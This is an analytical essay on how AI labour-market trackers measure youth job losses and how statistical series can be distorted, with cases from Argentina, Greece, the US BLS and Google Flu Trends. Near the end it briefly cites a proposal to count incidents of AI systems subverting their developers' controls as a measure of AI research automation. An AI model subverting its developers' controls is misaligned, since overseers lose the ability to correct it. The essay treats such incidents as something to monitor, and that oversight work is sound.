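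The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) gives researchers an official grouping of jobs by AI exposure. If every tracker published a series using these categories alongside its own, readers could rule out different definitions of an exposed job as a reason the trackers disagree.

### Whose jobs, and since when

The Canaries sample leaves out new firms, firms that closed and firms that changed payroll provider. It also overrepresents large employers and exposed occupations. To see how much these differences matter, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the sample with the American Community Survey, a yearly Census Bureau survey. The table shows how far young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind or moved ahead of their employment in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024.

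| | Payroll sample | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The survey's national gap was about a sixth as large as the payroll figure, and its margin of error included zero. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services. Part of the difference elsewhere may come from new population weights that the Census Bureau adopted in 2024, since the survey's gap grows to about 5 points without weights. That is still well under half the payroll figure of 13, so the payroll figure isn't a reliable estimate for all young Americans.

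The starting date also affects the result. Exposed jobs are often office jobs that people could do from home, so they held up better than others in the pandemic and then lost ground. An analyst using the same payroll data could report any of three changes in young workers' relative employment in the most exposed jobs up to mid-2026, depending on the starting date.

| Starting point | Change by mid-2026 |
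|---|---|
| Average of 2018–19 | About −17 points |
| Mid-2020 | About −30 points |
| November 2022 | About −18 points |

A decline measured from mid-2020 includes 13 points that only reversed a pandemic boom. The other two start dates give nearly the same result, because relative employment had returned to its pre-pandemic level by the time ChatGPT appeared. This is the best reply to the objection that the decline is only a return to normal.

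### Rival explanations for young workers' losses

Interest rates were the first alternative explanation for the decline among young workers in the most exposed jobs, and EIG's *Looking for the Ladder* is one of the critiques that proposed it. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. The decline stayed at about 18 percent when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. They acknowledge that this test is limited, because their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. The timing is more persuasive evidence against the interest-rate explanation, since the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

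*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) defends this view. But according to Stanford's dashboard, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and earlier declines probably had causes other than AI. So the popular chart showing young workers' employment falling as soon as ChatGPT appeared is poor evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall.

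Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring, because managers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they would have to train over video calls, and the jobs that people can do at home are often the ones that AI can help with. The economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found in Revelio's data that employers had cut the junior share of new hires in exposed occupations, but the link with AI faded once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same equation on the payroll data and found that the link grew stronger. By 2025, each standard deviation of AI exposure went with a drop of 1.06 percentage points in the junior share of hires, or 1.52 points after accounting for remote work.

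They attribute the contradiction to the data. They also note in a footnote that Revelio classifies a hire as junior by role, while the payroll study uses age. A 38-year-old who retrains and takes a beginner's post is junior in Revelio's data but not in the payroll study. Until someone applies both definitions to both data sets, remote work remains a serious candidate explanation.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared only occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the estimated decline shrank from 18 to 9 percent. In a second sample, it shrank from 19 to 6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Pandemic schooling may have left graduates less prepared, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of that effect. The researchers treat the two figures as the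 ends of a range.

Two studies of recent graduates also seem to conflict. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the household survey for June to August 2026 and finds no significant rise in graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the rise was still not significant. The paper did find some link between unemployment in 2026 and remote work.

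By contrast, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for the new graduates most exposed to AI. These results are compatible because Fairlie and Wu's main comparison averages over all graduates, and a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed in their data. The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. Such moves may also explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues see little change in pay, since a would-be programmer who works in a shop does not lower programmers' salaries.

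### Three headline figures from two measures

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the Stanford researchers' headline figure for young workers went from 13 to 16 to 19 percent. The first two numbers came from one measure and the third from another, so together they don't establish a steady rise.

The first two figures came from a regression that compares groups of workers within the same firm, so that a firm-wide hiring freeze does not count as an effect of AI. The 19 percent comes from a simpler comparison. Young workers' employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three, which leaves a gap of about 19 percent (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months, not six.

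With the old measure and the sample rules of August 2025, however, the estimate for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (roughly percent) and lost statistical significance, while the estimate for the next fifth grew from 10.5 to 12.8. The researchers had meanwhile improved how they match payroll job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations, and they say the within-firm estimates are sensitive to such changes.

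They disclosed all of this in an appendix and explained that the simpler measure "requires no modeling choices". *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (August 2026), a summary for general readers, also says that the within-firm estimates have become more sensitive to specification. They didn't hide the weaker result, but they did move the headline from a measure that had partly weakened to one that had strengthened, and a reader who remembers the 13 percent needs to know what happened to that estimate. Checking is harder than it should be, because anyone who wants an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) has to email the lab. The dashboard could show both measures every month.

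### What a year of updates has settled

The trackers' updates have ruled out mass job losses from AI up to mid-2026. Yale found a stable mix of occupations, Stanford found growth in every exposure group, and California found no statewide surge in claims. Federal Reserve staff reached a similar conclusion in an assessment mostly completed in June. Carollo and colleagues describe the labour-market effects as "small and somewhat mixed", with some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the transition to come later.

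The updates also show that the young workers' gap has continued to widen, though no faster than before. In autumn 2025, a sceptic could reasonably have expected it to close within a year. By the simpler measure, it grew by nearly half a point a month from November 2022 to July 2025, and by a little over a third of a point a month in the following eleven months. AI models improved enormously in that time, so the slower growth is puzzling if employment closely follows capability.

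More months of the same data will not settle the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and says claims of harm to particular groups are premature. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, allows that AI may be partly responsible for new graduates' difficulties. Both positions are defensible. The second has become somewhat more plausible because the gap outlasted the rise in interest rates, but the remote-work and education explanations also predict a lasting gap.

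### Reading all four

With four trackers available, people can cite the one that agrees with them and still quote only correct figures. A rule for interpreting all four would make this selective citation harder. The table lists the results to expect from each tracker under different explanations.

| Explanation | Stanford: young workers' gap | California: claims from exposed jobs | Yale: mix of occupations | Revelio: advertisement gap |
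|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms use AI instead of hiring beginners | Widens | Little change | Little change | Widens |
| Firms lay off exposed workers of all ages | May not widen, but older workers' employment falls too | Rise statewide | Changes faster | Widens |
| A general hiring slump hits beginners hardest | Narrows when hiring recovers | Rise and fall with other claims | Little change | Narrows when hiring recovers |

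The 2026 readings fit the first row best, except that Revelio's gap narrowed between July and September. The third row remains possible because hiring has stayed weak, and a recovery would be a good test. If young people in exposed jobs still lag once employers start hiring freely again, a general slump will be hard to defend as the explanation, but if the gap closes, it will be hard to argue that AI caused it.

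Gimbel expects the next big test to be a recession, which would give firms a reason to adopt AI quickly. She says a real disruption would show up as massive changes in the mix of jobs and in how long people from exposed occupations stay unemployed. She has not said how large those changes would have to be. The lab could set a threshold now, while hiring and layoffs are both low.

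## Who controls the series and the data

If Yale's Budget Lab published a threshold for disruption, it could apply that threshold only while it had funding and the government kept running the household survey. Every written commitment depends on people being free to keep it. Governments have overridden even the commitments of statistics offices, which are firmer than any AI tracker's and in some cases set in law.

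### Argentina's consumer prices

In 2006 inflation in Argentina passed 12 percent, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. In January 2007 the government took control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and fired the people who calculated the consumer price index. INDEC's published inflation figures stayed below 9.7 percent that year, although surveys of expected inflation reached 30 percent.

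Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, checked Argentina's official inflation figures from outside the country. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded prices daily from supermarket websites in five Latin American countries. He combined them using each country's official weights where he could. In Chile, online prices rose 3.0 percent a year and the official index rose 3.2 percent. In Venezuela, where inflation was high, the rates were 27.4 and 29.4 percent. In Argentina, online prices rose 20.1 percent a year and the official index rose 8.4 percent.

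He then looked for an innocent explanation. A second Argentine supermarket with richer customers gave a similar result, and so did the goods under price controls. When he copied INDEC's own basket of basic foods, its cost rose by 91 percent, compared with 31 percent in the official version. The official rate rose and fell at the right times, and Cavallo could reproduce it closely by taking a third of the online rate. He inferred that officials were probably leaving the thousands of individual prices alone and changing the totals at the end of the calculation, which only a handful of people saw. If so, an archive of the published index would have preserved the false figures, and an auditor would have needed the individual prices to find the fault.

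Staff independence failed as a safeguard because the government could replace anyone who objected. Private and provincial price indexes exposed the failure, and the government tried to suppress those too. In February 2011 it fined several economists and threatened them with jail if they kept publishing their own estimates. It could not stop Cavallo's software, which ran abroad.

The IMF moved much more slowly. In July 2011 it found Argentina in breach of its duty to report accurate data, and on 1 February 2013, six years after the takeover, it censured the country (IMF, 2013). The board lifted the censure on 9 November 2016. According to IMF (2016), a new government had repaired the index by then.

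INDEC had another dispute in 2026, over when to update its inflation index. It still calculated inflation with a basket from 2004 and planned to switch to spending patterns from a 2017–18 survey, MercoPress (2026) reported. The new index was due on 10 February, a date INDEC had announced months ahead, according to the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026). INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned on 2 February. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, said the change would wait until the fall in inflation was "totally consolidated", the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina shelves inflation revamp after statistics chief quits* (2026) reported. Monthly inflation had just risen for the fourth time in a row.

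Caputo argued that the new method would make little difference and that switching now would itself invite suspicion. The delay is much milder than what happened in 2007. A private estimate in El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* put inflation since December 2023 at 344.3 percent under the new method, 15.5 points above the official figure. That makes the price level about 3.6 percent higher (444.3 ÷ 428.8). By March 2011, the online index in Cavallo's study was nearly 50 percent above the official one. But a government that waits for good results before changing an index lets the results decide the date, which is motivated revision even if every price in the index is genuine. Later in the year, the cabinet chief still defended the existing method as "robust" (Diario Jornada, *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación*,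 2026).

### Greece's deficit and its chief statistician

Argentina's government punished people for publishing rival figures. In Greece, the courts punished a statistician for official figures that the European Union had accepted.

In the spring of 2009 Greece told the EU to expect a budget deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP that year. In October a newly elected government raised the forecast to 12.5 percent. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, had attached public reservations to Greek figures five times since 2004. A European Commission report in January 2010 described deliberate misreporting and political pressure on the statisticians. Eurostat could announce its doubts, but it didn't get the power to examine a government's accounts in depth until later in 2010.

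Greece then made its statistics office, ELSTAT, independent. Andreas Georgiou, who had worked at the IMF for 21 years, took charge in August 2010. In November ELSTAT put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent, up from the 13.6 percent reported in April, partly because it now counted some loss-making public companies as part of the government, as EU rules required. Eurostat published the figure without reservations, as it did every later set of deficit figures Georgiou submitted.

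A former member of ELSTAT's board accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify spending cuts, and prosecutors charged him in 2013. Investigators recommended dropping the case more than once, but higher courts reopened it, and the most serious charges did not end until 2019. In 2017 an Athens court gave him a two-year suspended sentence on a lesser charge of sending the figures to Eurostat without a vote by ELSTAT's board, although the European code of practice for statistics makes the head of the office solely responsible for deciding on methods and releases. Greece's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that he had not had a fair hearing, because the Supreme Court had not explained why it refused to refer his question about European law to the EU's court.

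Before 2010 Greece's statistical office had no real independence, and Eurostat's checks exposed the unreliable figures that resulted. After 2010 the figures were sound, but the law did not protect Georgiou, who was responsible for them. Eurostat repeatedly approved the figures, but that did little for him, and he left office in 2015 and spent years in court. A future head of ELSTAT who has to publish a larger deficit than ministers want will know what happened to him.

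### The dismissal of the US labor commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000, according to Legis1 (2026). Hours later President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, who was in the second year of a four-year term, and called the numbers "RIGGED". The commissioner has no part in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before release, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025).

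The accusation was easy to check against the bureau's published revisions. According to *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026), Trump claimed that she had faked good figures to help the Democrats before the 2024 election, and cited an overstatement of about 818,000 jobs. But the bureau itself had announced that correction in August 2024, less than three months before the vote, when it embarrassed the Democrats. The next yearly payroll correction also lowered the job count, so the monthly reports had made the economy look better than it was under both presidents.

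The fixed term did not stop the president from removing her. The administration had already removed another safeguard by disbanding the outside boards that advised the statistical agencies. Trump's first choice to succeed her was E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau. The White House withdrew his nomination because he lacked the votes in the Senate, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Pulls Antoni’s Nomination for Head of BLS* (2025). A career deputy ran the bureau for a year.

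The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist on the bureau's staff, as commissioner by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that there has been no evidence of manipulation. On the morning of the vote, the bureau published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing. Publishing them is better evidence of independence than any promise, because the staff knew what had happened last time. Matsumoto also made a useful promise that career staff would approve any change of method and announce it in advance with the supporting research.

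Mutikani reports that more than a third of the bureau's senior posts were estimated to be vacant at the start of 2026. The bureau has also cut the sample of prices behind the consumer price index and dropped about 350 producer price indexes. The administration plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees, and a former commissioner, Erica Groshen, fears that statisticians will be among them. Heidi Shierholz of the Economic Policy Institute, in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* (2026), expects that whistleblowers would expose direct meddling, but thinks that lost trust and funding may do more damage. Her concern matters for AI trackers because a smaller household survey would weaken Yale's index and the tests for job losses among graduates.

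Bloom and colleagues measured how far economic policy uncertainty rose after the firing and estimated what a rise of that size does to the economy. From this they concluded that public trust in the statistics is worth about $25 for every $1 of the agency's budget, a figure they call back-of-the-envelope. The firing came hours after a weak jobs report and a day after the White House set new tariffs on dozens of countries, so it is hard to tell how much of the uncertainty each one caused. Groshen, one of the four researchers, used to run the agency. It is plausible that losing trust hurts the economy, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

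### Google Flu Trends

A company that runs a series on its own data can distort the series without any political pressure, just by improving its product. In 2008 Google began estimating flu levels in the United States from people's searches. Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with past CDC figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that fitted best. Google's estimates were available almost immediately, without the CDC's lag of a week or two.

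The fit was partly luck, because with 50 million candidate search terms and only about 1,150 data points, many terms will match by chance or because they also peak in winter. The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball. In 2009 the service missed the first wave of swine flu, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised the model. In the winter of 2012–13 the service's estimates reached about twice the CDC's figure.

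David Lazer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2014 that Google Flu Trends had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Projecting forward the CDC's figures from three weeks earlier would have been more accurate.

They suspected that changes to the search engine were an important cause. In June 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Someone with a cold might now see flu mentioned and search for flu remedies, so flu searches would rise even if nobody else fell ill. Google's engineers made these changes to help users, but the extra searches raised the flu model's estimates. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published its 45 terms and outsiders could not rerun the model. Alarming news coverage probably contributed as well.

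Google adjusted the model in 2013 and again in 2014, when it began to feed in CDC data. In August 2015 it stopped publishing new estimates and offered its search data to the CDC and a few university and hospital researchers. People could measure the error in Google's estimates only because the CDC had kept counting doctor visits, even though Google's system was faster.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

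Anthropic's Economic Index, the best-known series of this kind about AI and work, shows which tasks people bring to Claude. The company samples conversations, and Claude matches each one to a list of tasks that the US government uses to describe occupations. The index also records where users are and whether they hand over whole tasks or work through them with Claude. Researchers can download the totals by task, country and US state under an open licence. Older releases stay online in dated folders, which makes Anthropic's archive better than those of most AI trackers.

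The sampling and the categories have changed with nearly every release.

| Release | Period covered | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | August 2025 | Adds location and businesses' use of Claude through their own software |
| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | Adds purpose, difficulty, success, skill and Claude's autonomy |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | Adds users' choice of model and length of experience |
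| June 2026 | April and May 2026 | Samples every day, labels what each conversation produced, and groups chat with Cowork, a product for longer tasks |

Appel, McCrory and colleagues made the September additions in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, and Anthropic (2026) describes the January ones. Outside programmers had to adapt one package for downloading the index to a new file layout in September 2025 and another in June 2026, according to a change log on CRAN (2026), a public library of add-ons for the statistics language R. Releases also come at irregular intervals, with gaps of 68 to 172 days between March 2025 and June 2026. In mid-November, Anthropic still marked the dashboard as last updated on 26 June.

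The people using Claude keep changing, which is the harder problem. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, between November and February, while personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent. The two changes cancel out, so the share of work conversations was 46 percent in both months. Anthropic explains that students in some countries were on holiday in February, and that many casual users had just signed up.

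The average hourly wage of the jobs that match people's tasks also fell, from $49.30 to $47.90. This might look as if AI were spreading to lower-paid work. Suppose instead that every existing user carried on exactly as before, and that newcomers asked about sports scores and the weather, which the index matched to jobs paying $30 an hour. The share of newcomers' conversations needed to explain the whole fall is

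(49.3 − 47.9) ÷ (49.3 − 30) ≈ 7 percent

The fall could have happened without any change in workplaces. Anthropic says that much of it came from simple factual questions and from programmers moving from the chat service to its programming tools. That move also shows up in the share of computing and mathematical tasks, which between August and February fell by 18 percent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 percent among businesses connecting their own software. An analyst with only the chat figures could conclude that programmers were losing interest in AI.

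The dates sampled also affect the figures. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to nearly 50 percent at weekends, and that questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Each earlier report relied on a single week, so a different week could have produced noticeably different figures. Daily sampling avoids this problem, but its figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Anthropic could restore the comparison if each new release also included results for one week chosen and analysed by the old rules.

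Anthropic could separate changes in who uses Claude from changes in the work users do by following a fixed group of accounts and publishing their results beside those of the full sample, as Stanford's payroll tracker already does for firms. Anthropic already sorts users by when they signed up, so it has most of what it needs. A fixed group has its own bias, since people who find Claude useless leave, but readers could see how far the two series differ.

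Claude also labels the conversations, and Anthropic replaces it with a better model every few months. A new version might label the same conversation differently, just as people with the same cough searched differently after Google changed its search page. Anthropic could test for this by having the old and new versions label the same stored conversations at each change. The index covers only Claude, which is one of several popular AI services. If writers moved to a rival's product, the index would show less writing no matter how much they used AI.

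In August 2026 Anthropic (2026) described a pilot that let outsiders study its usage data. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the questions, and the teams saw only the totals. Anthropic kept the right to review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the contracts allow the researchers to publish findings the company dislikes. Anthropic reports that the answers are sensitive to a question's wording and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Some questions that worked well on a public collection of chats gave misleading categories on Claude conversations.

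The pilot is a step forward because the teams chose their own questions and Anthropic released the totals from each project. But Anthropic can decline to repeat it, so it is a weaker safeguard than the CDC's flu counts, which Google could not stop.

### When the data belong to someone else

ADP owns the payroll records behind the Stanford researchers' dashboard, so the monthly figures on young workers depend on its continued consent. ADP might withdraw that consent for ordinary reasons, such as a change of management, a privacy complaint or a customer who dislikes the headlines.

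For several years, ADP gave the Federal Reserve anonymous payroll data, which helped Fed economists follow the job market between official reports. According to press reports in October 2025, ADP stopped in late August, soon after a Fed governor mentioned the data in a speech. A few weeks later, the government shutdown halted the official figures too.

ADP was within its rights, and it evidently has no general objection to openness, since its own researchers publish employment figures. Stanford could still reduce the risk by publishing the terms of its agreement, including how much notice ADP must give and whether ADP can see or delay the results. It could also ask for permission to keep the totals by age and occupation online if the partnership ends. With that permission, the past figures would stay available after the series stopped, as they did for Johns Hopkins's COVID-19 dashboard.

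### Proposals for public capacity

If private data can disappear and company indexes follow the company's product, a public body with a legal right to the data looks like the obvious remedy. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, October 2026) proposes one for the European Union, as a counterpart to Britain's AI Economics Institute. The article draws on a June workshop in Brussels, where participants gave priority to vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, AI-driven changes in firm structure, and workers' share of GDP.

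Goodger and Wierzbicka point out that nearly all evidence on adoption comes from self-reports by people and firms. AI companies have the usage records, but they gain if everyone believes that AI at work is inevitable. Goodger and Wierzbicka therefore want the law to require companies to give data access to researchers, who could then check the surveys against actual use. Under such a law, a company could not withdraw the kind of access that Anthropic granted to three teams.

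They would put the new body inside the European Commission's employment directorate and have it publish live dashboards instead of occasional reports. The Greek and Argentine cases show the risks of both choices. The directorate also writes employment policy, so its officials would be measuring a problem that their own laws are supposed to solve. Eurostat would be a safer place for the body because it has legal guarantees of independence and long practice in refusing to endorse bad figures. Live dashboards would overwrite earlier figures unless the body saved each version. The indicator on firms' structure also needs rewording. If it covers only changes "attributable to AI", somebody has to decide what caused each change before recording it, and that opinion becomes part of the data.

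A public body would also need figures from inside the AI companies, since Sarma and colleagues most want to watch how AI's role in its own development changes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI is automating AI research and with what effects. They argue that benchmark scores show what models could do, but not how much research the companies actually hand over or whether people can still supervise it. Their measures include how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' controls.

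They also include capital's share of research spending, which is roughly the share of spending on computers and staff that goes to computers. If a company spends $9 billion on computers and $1 billion on researchers, the share is 90 percent. It rises to about 95 percent if AI replaces half the researchers, but also if the price of chips doubles and nobody loses a job. Chan and colleagues accept that no single measure is enough and want people to read several together. For instance, they would worry if AI were making more of the important decisions while reviewers were finding more faults in its work.

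Companies can already produce some of these figures. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The second figure is close to what Chan and colleagues want to know about supervision. The first is harder to use as a series. If the agents became twice as fast and did the same work, the ratio would fall to three to one, and automation would seem to have declined. Anthropic also chose what to measure and when to publish, and it could stop reporting the figure next year.

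Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive measures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. This would make companies more willing to report, but it would leave outsiders with the least to check. In Argentina, only a few people saw the figures at the last stage, but Cavallo could test them because supermarket prices were public. AI companies' internal decisions have no public counterpart. The proposal offers a partial answer, because outside groups could estimate staff numbers and computing power use from public sources. If these estimates and the official total diverged for a year, the difference would need to be explained.

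The table sets the different arrangements against the kind of failure that the political cases revealed.

| Arrangement | Who could stop or distort the series | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| National institute | Ministers, through its budget and its head | Private series, foreign statistics offices |
| Unit in the Commission's employment directorate | Officials responsible for employment policy | Eurostat, national surveys |
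| Confidential reports to one government | Companies that report, officials who add up the totals | Estimates from public sources, whistleblowers |
| Company index | The company, even by improving its product | Household and business surveys |

No arrangement in the table is safe alone, and the cases suggest which protections are worth having. The law could let the government dismiss the head of an AI statistics body only for proven misconduct. Such a rule would have helped McEntarfer but not Georgiou, whose trouble came from prosecutors and courts, so the law should also protect officials from charges over figures produced by the accepted method. Researchers who use company data need protection too, because a right of access is of little use if a government can fine them for what they publish.

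The most useful protection against political interference is probably for two independent bodies to hold the same records. If AI companies had to file them with both a British and a European body, each under its own law and budget, a minister who disliked one body's results could not change the other's. Their totals would sometimes differ for honest reasons, such as different definitions. The two bodies could publish the gap and the reasons for it every quarter, so readers would notice if it suddenly widened.
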